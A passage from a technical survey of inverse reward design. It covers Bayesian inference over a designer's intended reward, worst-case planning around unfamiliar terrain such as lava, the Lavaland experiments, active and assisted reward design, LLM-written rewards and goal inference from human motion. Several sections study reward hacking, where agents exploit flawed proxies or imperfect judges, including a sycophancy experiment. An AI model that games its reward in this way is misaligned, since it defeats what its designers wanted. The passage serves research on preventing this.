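3. The true value of that behaviour is w*ᵀφ̃.
4. She chooses well but not perfectly, so P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*ᵀφ̃).

The last line is the noisy-rationality formula again, with "write down w̃" as the action. A higher β now means a better reward designer. The proxy's weights affect the formula only through φ̃, that is, through the behaviour they produce in training. If grass penalties of 3 and 10 produce the same training routes, the robot learns the same thing from either.

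Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for a candidate w:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w), where Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β wᵀφ̃(v)) dv.

The integral runs over every proxy v that Alice could have written, and φ̃(v) is the behaviour that v would have produced. In some cases the integral is the only term that distinguishes one candidate reward from another. Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, a short one of 3 cells, one of them grass, and a long one of 5 dirt cells. Each cell costs 1, and Alice's proxy sends the robot the long way. The robot considers two possibilities, that grass costs nothing extra and that it costs 10 extra. The long route contains no grass, so it is worth −5 either way, and exp(β wᵀφ̃) is the same for both candidates. The integral differs because it also includes the short route that Alice passed up, which is worth −3 if grass costs nothing extra and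 −13 if it costs 10 extra.

To keep the sum small, suppose she could have written only two proxies, one for each route, and let β = 1. If grass is harmless, the probability that she picks the proxy for the long route is e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻³), or 0.12. If grass is costly, it is e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻¹³), or 0.9997. After seeing her pick that proxy, a robot that started with even odds assigns a probability of 89% to grass being costly.

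### Two ways round the constant

With more than a handful of possible proxies, nobody can compute Z̃(w) exactly. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable. Ordinary Bayesian inference already involves a constant that makes the posterior sum to 1, but it is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in sampling methods that compare candidates by their ratio. Z̃(w) is different for each candidate and doesn't cancel. Computing it also requires solving a planning problem for each proxy in the integral, to find out what the robot would have done with that proxy. The two constants are easy to confuse. One reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* mistook Z̃(w) for the ordinary one and suspected that the paper was confused on a central point, until the authors' reply explained the difference.

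The first approximation replaces the integral with a sample of N proxies:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β wᵀφ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β wᵀφᵢ).

The robot solves the training environment once for each sampled proxy, stores the resulting feature totals φᵢ, and reuses them for every candidate. The extra first term, φ_w, comes from the behaviour the robot would produce if it optimised the candidate w itself, so it requires solving one more planning problem per candidate. The group added this term because including it worked better in practice. Hadfield-Menell later suggested that this was because the largest term in a sum of exponentials tends to dominate the sum, and no behaviour can score higher under w than behaviour optimised for w.

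If that one term dominates, the likelihood is roughly exp(−β(wᵀφ_w − wᵀφ̃)). The difference in the exponent is the regret, or how much reward Alice would have lost in training by writing this proxy if w were what she really wanted. A candidate w stays plausible as long as this loss is small. On a map without lava, Alice would have lost nothing by leaving out a lava penalty, so a candidate with that penalty stays as plausible as it was.

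The second approximation compares the proxy's behaviour with the other trajectories the robot could have taken, and leaves the other proxies out of it:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(wᵀφ(ξ)) dξ)^β.

This turns the posterior into that of maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that applies the noisy-rationality formula to whole trajectories. The robot solves the training environment using the proxy, records the feature totals φ̃, and runs IRL as if a person had given it β demonstrations with those totals. The more it trusts Alice as a designer, the more demonstrations it assumes. In the grass example, the two methods agree when β = 1 and differ slightly when β = 2. If grass is harmless, the probability of what Alice did at β = 2 is 1.8% when the robot compares proxies and 1.4%, or 0.12 squared, when it counts two demonstrations.

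### Lava, gold and the average

The robot now considers three possible weights for lava, −10, 0 and +10, and initially treats them as equally likely. The training map has no lava, so neither φ̃ nor any alternative to it contains a lava cell. The lava weight therefore doesn't affect the calculation, and the three values remain equally likely. In the test environment, the robot must choose between a 5-cell route with one lava cell and an 8-cell route without lava. Each cell subtracts 1 from a route's total reward. Both routes end at the target, so the target's reward doesn't affect the choice.

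| Lava weight | Short route over lava | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −8 |
| 0 (Alice's proxy) | −5 | −8 |
| +10 | 5 | −8 |
| Average of the three | −5 | −8 |
| Worst of the three | −15 | −8 |

A robot that follows the proxy crosses the lava, and so does one that does the Bayesian inference correctly and maximises expected reward. Only the robot that plans for the worst case goes round it. The second robot crosses because, with linear rewards, maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, and the average lava weight is 0. Hadfield-Menell said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that maximising expected reward behaves much like following the literal proxy.

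The robot is uncertain about value, not physics. It may know that it can drive over lava and come out the other side. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, suggested that this could still be bad because someone might touch the robot afterwards and burn their hands.

The same table shows that worst-case planning can leave the robot worse off. If the unfamiliar cell is a pot of gold worth +10, the robot walks past it and ends up 13 worse off. If the cell is lava, caution leaves the robot 7 better off, and if the cell is neither, the detour leaves it 3 worse off. By the robot's own beliefs, caution loses 3 on average. Those beliefs alone therefore can't justify worst-case planning, and anyone defending it must also argue that bad surprises are more likely, or larger, than good ones.

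Hadfield-Menell accepted roughly this in the interview. He said that he had chosen the symmetric prior out of laziness and that it ought to allow for catastrophic failures. Filan pointed out that making extreme values more likely would help only if the added probability went to bad outcomes. In the lava example, a robot that maximises expected reward would take the detour unprompted once it thought −10 more likely than +10 by over 30 percentage points. That seems a more honest way to be careful, but somebody has to supply the probabilities, and worst-case planning is appealing because it doesn't need them.

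Krakovna (2018), in *Deep Safety*, worried that such a robot might avoid anything new, whether lava or gold. In a home or on a street, where most new things are harmless, such caution could make a robot nearly useless. *Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges the problem and expects the eventual remedy to be follow-up questions to the designer.

### What counts as the worst case

In practice the robot draws a set of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and guards against the worst of them. It can do this for whole trajectories, choosing

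ξ* = argmax over ξ of minᵢ wᵢᵀφ(ξ),

or separately at every step, choosing

ξ* = argmax over ξ of Σₜ minᵢ wᵢᵀφ(sₜ).

The difference appears when there is a second unfamiliar terrain, ice. One sample has lava at −10 and ice at +10, and another has the reverse. A 5-cell route that crosses one cell of each is worth −5 under both samples, because the −10 and +10 cancel. A robot that picks the worst sample for each trajectory therefore prefers this route to the 8-cell detour. A robot that picks the worst sample for each step counts −10 for the lava under one sample and −10 for the ice under the other, so it values the route at −25 and takes the detour.

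The per-step rule treats both terrains as bad even though neither sample does, which may be justified because two samples can miss that possibility. If there are four unfamiliar terrains, each equally likely to be bad, neutral or good, only one sample in 81 will have all four bad. The per-trajectory rule needs such a sample to be properly cautious about a route that crosses all four, while the per-step rule only needs each terrain to be bad in at least one sample. Hadfield-Menell's group offered this explanation after comparing planners and finding that the per-step rule was substantially more robust and that the choice between the two rules mattered more than anything else they varied.

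The per-step rule is also easier to compute, because the robot can work out the worst value of each cell in advance and then solve an ordinary planning problem. For whole trajectories, the worst sample depends on the entire route, so the reward no longer splits into steps and the robot needs a method based on linear programming instead.

The number of samples determines how cautious the robot is. Hadfield-Menell relates the method to value-at-risk, a financial measure based on a low percentile of the possible outcomes. The worst of a thousand samples falls at a much lower percentile than the worst of ten, so a robot with more computing time to draw samples will be more cautious unless someone corrects for this.

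### Worse than what?

Hadfield-Menell's first attempt at worst-case planning failed completely, and he told AXRP that it took him a long time to find out why. The cause was an ambiguity that is harmless in ordinary planning. Adding 20 points to every route's reward doesn't change which route is best, so the robot can't infer from anything Alice writes whether those points are there. The posterior does not favor either version, and an approximate sampling method will return some samples with a large arbitrary constant and some without.

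In the lava example, suppose the sample with lava at −10 has 20 added to the value of every route. The lava route is then worth 5, −5 and 5 under the three samples, and the safe route 12, −8 and −8. The worst cases are −5 and −8, so the robot drives into the lava. The one sample in which lava is dangerous no longer affects the choice, because the added constant keeps it from being the worst case for either route. A robot that averages over the samples would make the same choice with or without the constant, since it raises both averages by the same amount.

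The cure is to subtract from each sample the value cᵢ that it gives to some common reference, and to maximise minᵢ (wᵢᵀφ(ξ) − cᵢ). The spurious 20 is in the reference as well, so it disappears. Hadfield-Menell's group tried three references:

- The initial state. The robot judges every plan against staying where it is, and tends to stay put when it is very unsure.
- The feature totals from training, φ̃. When unsure, the robot tries to reproduce the kind of experience it would have had in the training environment.
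- The logarithm of the maximum-entropy constant, log ∫ exp(wᵢᵀφ(ξ)) dξ. This makes each value the log-probability of the route under wᵢ, which roughly corrects for how much reward is available in total.

The training totals worked best in their comparison. The group attributed this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant the robot could usually find a test route much like one from training. They expected the best choice to depend on the situation, since staying put is a sensible default for a robot in a garden but dangerous for a car on a motorway.

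The designer no longer has to list the dangers, but she, or whoever builds the planner, still has to decide what the robot should do when it doesn't know what to do. Filan had objected that a robot that interprets its instructions is harder to predict than one that obeys them, much as a search engine is harder to predict than a text editor. Hadfield-Menell sees an advantage in having to make this decision, because the designer can restore some predictability by choosing the reference point, which determines how the robot behaves when it can't infer what she wants.

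A later imitation learning method, from *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), builds the reference into its objective by comparing the robot's performance with a human demonstrator's under the sampled rewards. The robot hedges by copying the demonstrator in states where the sampled rewards differ, but it can try to do better than her where they are consistently high or low.

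### Lavaland

In the experiments, a simulated robot moved in four directions on a grid of dirt, grass, lava and targets. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava. They compared a robot that followed the proxy literally with robots that used one of the two approximations, under four conditions.

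| Condition | What the robot senses | Source of the proxy | How lava can mislead a literal robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator per terrain, including lava | Random choice | The lava weight is arbitrary |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with indicators for dirt, grass and target | Random choice | One sensor reads lava as a target, the other as grass |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell | A linear fit to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target | The fit gives lava an arbitrary value |
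| Classifier features | 50 numbers per cell | Rewards for the labels of a dirt–grass–target classifier | The classifier may label lava as a target |

The side-effects condition is the lava example on a larger map. In the reward-hacking condition, the two sensors always give the same reading during training, so only the sum of their weights affects what the robot does there. A proxy that relies entirely on the first sensor is therefore no more probable than a reward that relies entirely on the second. When the robot meets a lava cell that the first sensor reads as a target and the second as grass, the candidate rewards give the cell different values. They all give a real target the same value, so the cautious robot goes there.

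The conditions with 50 numbers per cell are harder because nothing in the robot's input labels a cell as lava. Each terrain produces readings with its own averages and spread. Dirt, grass and targets differ from one another in only a few of the ways 50 numbers can vary, so training leaves many combinations of the weights almost unconstrained. Lava differs from the familiar terrains along some of those combinations, so the samples differ in the rewards they assign to lava cells, and the robot avoids those cells.

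IRD with worst-case planning reduced contact with lava in the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions, and the results with raw observations were similar. Every method did much worse with classifier features. The paper shows the contact rates in a bar chart without exact figures.

The classifier hurt the literal robot's performance because it labels each cell before the reward is computed, and one mislabelled cell is enough to attract the robot. If a map had five lava cells and the classifier independently mistook each for a target with probability one third, at least one would look like a target 87% of the time. The problem for IRD was that the robot was looking for a linear reward on the 50 raw numbers, but Alice's proxy applied to the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers. The robot had to find a linear reward that reproduced the training behaviour at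 all, and also work out how uncertain it should be. With raw observations, the proxy was itself linear in the 50 numbers, so the first task was almost trivial.

These experiments are weak evidence about robots. The researchers had chosen their planner, the per-step rule with the training reference, by comparing six versions in the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions, so the results in those two conditions probably overstate how well it works. The fraction of runs in which the robot entered lava also doesn't reflect the length of its detours, and a robot that never moved would have a perfect score. No human designer took part. In two conditions a computer picked the proxy at random, and in the other two the researchers set the rewards themselves, at +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. A reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* asked for a realistic problem with a reward from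 an actual person. The experiments do show that the inference can find the gaps in a reward function without a list of what might fill them, at least when the gaps are as clear-cut as these. Krakovna doubted that disagreements between sensors would be as easy to detect in a more complex environment.

The authors' own list of limitations is longer:

- The rewards are linear, and the method can't be expected to work unless something close to the true reward is among the candidates. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, there would probably be no such candidate. Brown dirt is partly red, so any linear penalty on redness that was strong enough to rule out lava would also fall on the dirt.
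- Inference has to solve planning problems over and over. On a small grid this is affordable, and on anything much bigger it becomes the bottleneck.
- The error model treats a designer's mistakes as random noise. People also make systematic mistakes, such as forgetting the same kind of thing every time.
- They had run no studies with human subjects.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses the same likelihood as inverse reward design to combine several proxies, each written for its own environment. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also prepares the robot for a set of rewards, but it defines the set as those sufficiently correlated with the true reward instead of inferring what a designer meant.

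### What the designer had in mind

IRD replaces the assumption that Alice wrote the right reward with an assumption about her beliefs. The robot has to know the training environment M̃, which is the world she thought she was writing for, and π, which is how she thought the robot would respond.

The published method takes as given M̃, the environment the designer had in mind when writing the reward. Sometimes that is reasonable. Hadfield-Menell's example on AXRP is a company that fills a warehouse with mock living rooms and has engineers adjust the reward until a household robot behaves well in all of them. The company then has a record of M̃. But a designer may also have considered cases she never tested, or overlooked something that was in the test rooms all along. Hadfield-Menell describes the imagined environment in those situations as part of the designer's mental state, which the robot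 would have to estimate.

A mistake about M̃ can be dangerous. In the lava example, the robot might wrongly believe that Alice had tested it on a map with the same two routes, 5 cells over lava or 8 cells around it. Her proxy, with lava at 0, would have sent the robot over the lava, and she apparently didn't object. If β = 1 and she was choosing between two proxies, one for each route, the probability that she would write the one that crosses the lava is 0.0009 if lava is worth −10, 0.95 if it is worth 0, and almost 1 if it is worth +10. The robot's probability that lava is harmful therefore falls from one third to about 0.05%. The chance that any of 100 samples from this posterior has lava at −10 is under 5%, so worst-case planning is unlikely to help. The opposite mistake, thinking that Alice had overlooked lava when she had considered it and didn't mind, leads only to a detour, so a robot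 that is unsure what its designer considered should probably assume that she considered less.

The agent model can go wrong in a similar way. A designer whose test robot plans only a few steps ahead may add a bonus at each waypoint to keep it moving towards the target, and with this proxy the robot gets there. If IRD is then applied to the proxy with a model of a far-sighted robot, it will calculate that the robot circled the waypoints in training, collecting bonuses. Because IRD assumes that the robot's behaviour in training was roughly what the designer wanted, it will infer that she wanted the robot to circle.

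## Narrowing the uncertainty with more rewards and questions to the designer

A robot that always plans for the worst case never learns whether the unfamiliar cell was lava or gold. To find out, it needs more evidence from Alice. Some of that evidence comes from work she does anyway, because engineers usually revise a reward after they first write it.

### One reward per environment

Engineers usually tune a single reward until it works on every training map at once, and a change that fixes one map often breaks another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ellis Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let the designer write a separate proxy for each map, which they call independent reward design. Taken literally, the proxies may contradict one another, but the robot treats each as evidence about one shared true reward. If the designer's errors on different maps are unrelated,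 the likelihoods multiply:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N, M̃₁, …, M̃_N) ∝ P(w) · Πᵢ P(w̃ᵢ | w, M̃ᵢ).

Suppose two maps each offer a short route over one grass cell and a detour over dirt. On map 1, the detour is 2 cells longer, and Alice gives grass an extra penalty of 10, so the robot takes the detour. On map 2, the detour is 6 cells longer, and she gives grass an extra penalty of 1, so the robot crosses the grass. The robot considers true extra penalties of 0, 4 and 10, which it initially treats as equally likely. As in the earlier examples, β = 1 and Alice has one possible proxy per route.

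| True extra cost of grass | Likelihood on map 1 | Likelihood on map 2 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 85% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 2% |

The robot favours 4, a number Alice never wrote. It would still favour 4 if she had written 100 on map 1, but averaging her numbers would then give 50.5 and send the robot on the long detour on map 2.

The researchers compared independent with joint design in two studies with crowd workers. In one, 30 people used sliders to set terrain weights for five grid worlds. In the other, 60 people set four weights for a simulated seven-jointed arm, which had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Participants saw a trajectory that was optimal for a hidden true reward, and everyone used both methods to try to find weights that reproduced it. Averaged over the two studies, independent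 design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use.

Some of this gain might have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from writing separate proxies, so the researchers also applied IRD to the jointly designed rewards. This reduced regret in the grid worlds, but independent design still did significantly better in both studies.

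In follow-up experiments on a wider range of grid worlds, independent design had smaller average benefits, reducing time by 25.7% and regret by 43.6%. It helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains per map, the trade-offs were easy under either method, and with all five, the designer still had to consider every terrain at once. Maps on which many weights reproduced the target trajectory took less time but led to higher regret because they ruled out fewer candidates.

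The participants in these studies were real people, but they were copying a trajectory rather than deciding what they wanted, so the studies don't test whether independent design helps a designer who has forgotten something. The robot also planned with the posterior mean, which, as in the lava example, gives no protection against terrain missing from every map.

### Asking her to choose between proxies

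The robot mainly learns which behaviour Alice likes best in the training environment, even from a perfect proxy. *Active Inverse Reward Design* illustrates the problem with a flight-shopping assistant. Alice adjusts its reward until it buys the $7 nonstop flight she wants. She also dislikes overnight flights, but she forgets to penalise them because the assistant never wrongly picks one during training.

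The assistant can learn about this by asking her to choose between two proxies that ignore stops. One would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 overnight flight. She wants neither, but her choice of the $8 flight is evidence that she dislikes flying overnight. A series of these questions can reveal how she ranks bad options, which a single best proxy cannot.

The robot picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

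gain = H(answer | evidence so far) − E_w[H(answer | w)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is how unsure the robot is about the designer's answer, and the second is how unsure it would still be if it knew her true reward, averaged over the candidates. If two proxies produce equally good behaviour under every candidate, she will choose at random. Both terms are then 1 bit, so the gain is zero even though the robot cannot predict her answer. If half the candidates favour each proxy and she picks the better one 88% of the time, the gain is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits.

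Questions come in two forms. A discrete query offers a short list of complete reward functions. The robot builds the list greedily from a pool of proxies whose behaviour it has computed in advance, each time adding the proxy that raises the gain most. A feature query fixes most of the weights at informative values and lets Alice set the rest, perhaps with sliders. Both forms also make the inference easier, because the normalising constant, which was hard to compute in IRD, now sums only over the options in the query.

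The researchers tested the method on flight shopping and on a grid with 20 hot or cold objects, measuring regret in 100 unseen environments. They report it as curves, and the comparisons are clear:

- Randomly chosen small queries led to lower regret than full IRD after as few as five questions, although larger queries did better at the start.
- Greedily chosen queries did substantially better than random ones, and matched an expensive search over 10,000 queries.
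- Feature queries worked well even with a single free weight.
- When the true reward was quadratic, the robot could still learn it from questions about linear rewards. If it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear too, it became confident and had high regret.

A simulated designer, rather than a person, answered all of these questions. It chose according to the same formula, with the same β, that the robot used for inference. The researchers expected people to choose more accurately from a short list than from a huge space of rewards, but did not test this. To ask about lava, the robot would also have to show Alice a map with lava on it.

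### Showing her where the reward might fail

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot chooses the next environment. The designer writes a proxy reward, and the robot updates its belief and searches a large set of development environments for the one where it expects to learn the most about the true reward. The designer then revises her reward to work there as well, or writes a separate one for that environment, and the process repeats.

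In the lava example, the three equally likely weights for lava amount to 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Another map without lava would not reduce it. A map with the same two routes as the test environment would reduce it by an expected 0.84 bits, because the candidate weights rank the routes differently. The search also tends to find failures for this reason, since the current proxy is more likely to produce the wrong behaviour where plausible rewards lead to different behaviours.

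He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car merging into the leftmost lane among traffic cones and other cars. With simulated designers, their method reduced regret faster than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Crowded scenes were often repetitive, while one informative scene was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash.

They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. Here the true reward was unknown, so they counted violations such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The experts' rewards led to the fewest violations when the robot chose the environments by information gain. In some of the scenes that experts rated as the clearest failures, the car broke none of the rules, for instance because it narrowly avoided a collision, so an automatic search for violations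 would have missed them.

This is better evidence about actual reward design than the crowd-worker studies, since the experts chose the behaviour they preferred, but the sample is small. The other cars drove at constant speed whatever the robot did, so the experiment didn't test rewards for interacting with people. The robot could also only propose scenes from its development set, so it can't query the designer about lava, for example, unless someone has put lava into the simulator.

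In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much a designer would have to specify in advance for a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy defined on outcomes, if she could not rely on seeing the right environments. Under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to carry at least KL(V ‖ v)/p bits of information about the true reward. Here V is the lowest acceptable performance, v is slightly above what the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary reward, and KL measures how different these two levels are when treated as probabilities. Each outcome has an average chance, across environments, that a capable agent can bring it about, and p is the largest of these averages.

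If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. The bound grows with 1/p because the designer has to identify roughly 1/p safe outcomes before one turns out to be attainable. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the value of others. In He and Dragan's car example, by contrast, six feature weights determine the value of every trajectory. A few questions can therefore remove much of the uncertainty, but only if those six features capture what people care about.

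### Robustness without a posterior

Little work from 2025 or 2026 uses inverse reward design directly. The closest is *CRED* (2026), which keeps a posterior over linear reward weights and chooses informative environments. But it learns from people's preferences between trajectories, so it has no written proxy reward to interpret and does not condition on what a designer had in mind.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* replaces the posterior with an assumption about correlation. It supposes that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r in the situations that a known reference policy visits, and trains the robot for the worst reward consistent with that. With the proxy rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the robot maximises

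r · E[proxy] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[proxy]²).

E[proxy] is the new policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how much the situations it visits differ from those the reference policy visits. At r = 1 the penalty vanishes and the robot optimizes only the proxy. At r = 0.6 the proxy has a weight of 0.6 and the penalty a weight of 0.8.

The reference policy plays a role similar to IRD's training environment, since the proxy is informative only about situations that policy visits. But the method doesn't model why the designer chose the proxy, and it has no probabilities over rewards that her answers could update. In simulations including traffic control, pandemic response and glucose monitoring, it achieved better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalises straying from the reference policy. The worst-case scores exclude trajectories that reach situations the reference policy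 never visits, so they are weak evidence about dangers like lava. Someone also has to choose r, and the best value found ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

A simpler approach is to discount whatever seems uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by

μ / (1 + λ(aσ_m + bσ_h)).

μ is the action's average estimated value, σ_m the disagreement among several learned value estimates, and σ_h the disagreement among human raters. The constants λ, a and b set the strength of the discount. This keeps neither a posterior over objectives nor a design environment. If every rater makes the same mistake, σ_h is zero and provides no warning.

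On a 10-by-10 grid with deceptive rewards, the method cut visits to traps by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. Mean reward fell from 166 to 1.2. Singha describes the low reward as intentional, because the traps gave high rewards, but reaching the goal gave 10, so the agent may often have failed to reach it too. The raters were simulated. When values are negative, the formula also makes a harmful action more attractive if its value is uncertain. For example, if the denominator is 5, an action worth −10 scores −2 and ranks above a certain −5.

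### Letting a language model write the reward

Much recent work automates the designer's trial and error. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to split an instruction into subtasks and write several reward functions as code. The system trains a robot policy on each reward function. The model then examines videos of the results, scores the subtasks and revises the best reward function.

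The main comparison was with Eureka, an earlier system that revises rewards using statistics, without watching the robot. On four simulated humanoid tasks, the new agent scored 0.70 for following instructions, Eureka scored 0.47, and rewards written by people scored 0.25. Eureka completed slightly more tasks than the new agent, but in one task the humanoid trained with its reward threw a package to its destination instead of pushing it gently. Another language model assigned the scores for following instructions, so they are not direct evidence of how people would have judged the behavior.

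*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives reason to be careful with such scores. It compared six reward-writing methods and tested 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped. Two of its authors also rated videos of the trained robots. Their judgements of whether a task was complete correlated well with benchmark scores on simple manipulation (0.78), but poorly on assistive tasks (0.36) and humanoid tasks (0.26). One simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A video does not show force, so a model judging by video can easily miss this.

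The agent and Eureka each search for one good reward and then optimise it, without inferring a posterior over what the person wanted. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates uncertainty about which parts of the reward code need refinement, not about the designer's objective. These systems record the environments in which they tested each reward, information that IRD needs and often has to guess. Using it would require a model of how the language model's choice of reward depends on the person's wishes, because the IRD likelihood was written for a human designer.

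Choosing where to ask for human judgement is also a problem in training language models. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies which outputs should receive ground-truth labels before a model is trained against an imperfect automated judge. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the judge with samples of the model's current outputs left the judge's errors in place, and training exploited them. With the same number of labels, the paper's method did better by sampling from a distribution derived from the model that training against the judge would produce. The method corrects a single reward and keeps no posterior, but like He and Dragan's robot, it looks for mistakes beyond the cases the current system already handles.

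## Learning a person's objective from actions and corrections during a task

A robot can question its designer before it starts work, but it usually works beside someone else, whose goals may change from day to day. That person is unlikely to stop and write a reward function, so the robot has to learn from what they do during the task, quickly enough to use what it learns before the task ends.

### Inference from half a trajectory

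Bayesian IRL scores a complete trajectory under each candidate objective. Someone who has taken two steps across a kitchen hasn't completed anything yet, and those two steps earn almost no reward by themselves. Dragan's group therefore had the robot add up the probabilities of all the complete trajectories that begin with what it has seen:

P(u_H^{0:t} | x⁰, u_R, θ_H) = ∫ P(u_H | x⁰, u_R, θ_H) du_H^{t+1:T}.

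The left side is the probability of the person's actions up to time t, and the integral runs over everything she might do afterwards. The robot computes this probability for each candidate θ_H and then applies Bayes' rule.

For example, a woman walks from the table to either the fridge or the sink, passing the kitchen island on its left or its right. The fridge can be reached by two left-hand routes, of 4 and 5 metres, and one right-hand route of 6 metres. The sink is 6 metres away on the left and 5 on the right. Each metre reduces the reward by 1, and β = 1. If she wants the fridge, the left-hand routes have a total weight of e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵ and the right-hand route has a weight of e⁻⁶, so she goes left with probability 0.91. If she wants the sink, she goes left with probability 0.27. A robot that initially assigned equal probability to the two goals therefore assigns 0.77 to the fridge once she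 turns left.

These probabilities come from dividing by the total over all routes to the same goal. Without that division, the robot would favour the fridge before she had moved, only because it is nearer.

Real movement can continue in infinitely many ways, so the sum over continuations becomes an integral. When only the person's destination is unknown, Dragan's group approximated this integral with Laplace's method, which uses the best continuation and accounts for others close to it. In the kitchen example, keeping only the best route in each sum gives 73% instead of 77%.

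### A partner that anticipates

Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested whether people work better with a robot that makes such predictions. Participants played an online, two-player version of the travelling-salesman problem, the problem of finding the quickest way to visit a set of places. Each participant and a robot avatar had to clear five or six tasks on a screen. Either player could do some tasks alone, while others needed both at once.

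The robot worked out the fastest joint plan and carried out its own half. Three versions differed in when they revised the plan:

- The Fixed robot kept to it unless it broke down, for instance because the person had already done the robot's next task.
- The Reactive robot replanned whenever the person reached a task.
- The Predictive robot replanned while she was still on her way.

The Predictive robot inferred the destination from the avatar's motion for half the participants, while for the other half the program gave it the destination as soon as the participant clicked on it. When inferring, the robot treated a step as more probable the more that step raised V_g, the value of being at a given distance from task g. Because V_g already accounts for the rest of the journey, the robot didn't need to sum explicitly over possible continuations.

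Liu and colleagues recruited 234 people and excluded 38, 32 of them for failing attention checks, which left 196 for analysis. Each participant played 15 rounds with each of three robots: Fixed, Reactive and one kind of Predictive. The ratings in the table combine answers to questions about fluency, contribution, trust, capability and perceptiveness.

| Comparison | Time saved per round | Extra solo tasks done by the robot, out of 39 | Gain in rating (7-point scale) |
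|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive over Fixed | 0.52 s | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Predictive (inferring) over Reactive | 0.47 s | 4.0 | 0.91 |
| Predictive (told the goal) over Reactive | 0.69 s | 2.3 | 1.44 |

The robot that inferred the person's goal was wrong 27% of the time, but it still saved about two thirds as much time as the robot that was given the goal. Constant replanning probably helped, because the robot could correct a wrong guess as it observed more of the person's movements. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument about another doubtful assumption in the planner, that the person will behave optimally after finishing her current task.

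The middle column is harder to interpret. The inferring robot did more solo tasks than the robot that knew the goal, and Liu and colleagues suspect this was because wrong guesses led it to do something else. How often the two players went for the same solo task is a better sign of coordination. This happened 18.1% of the time with the Fixed robot, 14.6% with the Reactive robot, 8.6% with the inferring robot and 1.5% with the robot that knew the goal.

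Participants only clicked on a destination, and the program drew their avatar's path, curving it deliberately so that the inference would sometimes fail. So the study is good evidence that people notice and like a partner that anticipates them, even one that is often wrong, but weak evidence that the inference works on real human movement. The time savings may also not be typical, because the researchers chose layouts where simulations predicted a clear difference, in either direction, between the Reactive and Predictive robots.

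### Learning from a push

Knowing where a person is heading gives a robot little information about how she wants it to do its own part of the work. If a robot arm is carrying her mug too high above the table, she may push the arm down. Most robots that work in contact with people treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the usual method, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when she lets go, so she has to hold it down all the way to the table.

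In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) treat the person's push as evidence that she prefers another trajectory to the planned one. The reward is again a weighted sum of a trajectory's feature totals, θ·Φ(ξ), and only she knows the weights θ. The model also includes a small penalty on her effort, because it assumes she would rather not push. The robot learns in five steps.

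1. It plans the trajectory ξ_R that is best under its current estimate θ̂.
2. She pushes. The robot spreads the displacement smoothly along the path, keeping both ends fixed, and takes the result as her intended trajectory: ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H. U_H is the force at the moment of the push, A⁻¹ does the spreading and μ sets its size.
3. It assumes noisy rationality over intended trajectories: P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − c‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²). The second term is her effort.
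4. The normalising constant is an integral over every trajectory she might have intended. Laplace's method around the planned trajectory turns it into roughly exp(θ·Φ(ξ_R)), so the log-likelihood becomes θ·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)), plus a term that doesn't depend on θ.
5. It adds the logarithm of a bell-shaped prior centred on the old estimate, −‖θ − θ̂‖²/(2α), and looks for the maximum. Setting the derivative to zero gives

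θ̂_new = θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)).

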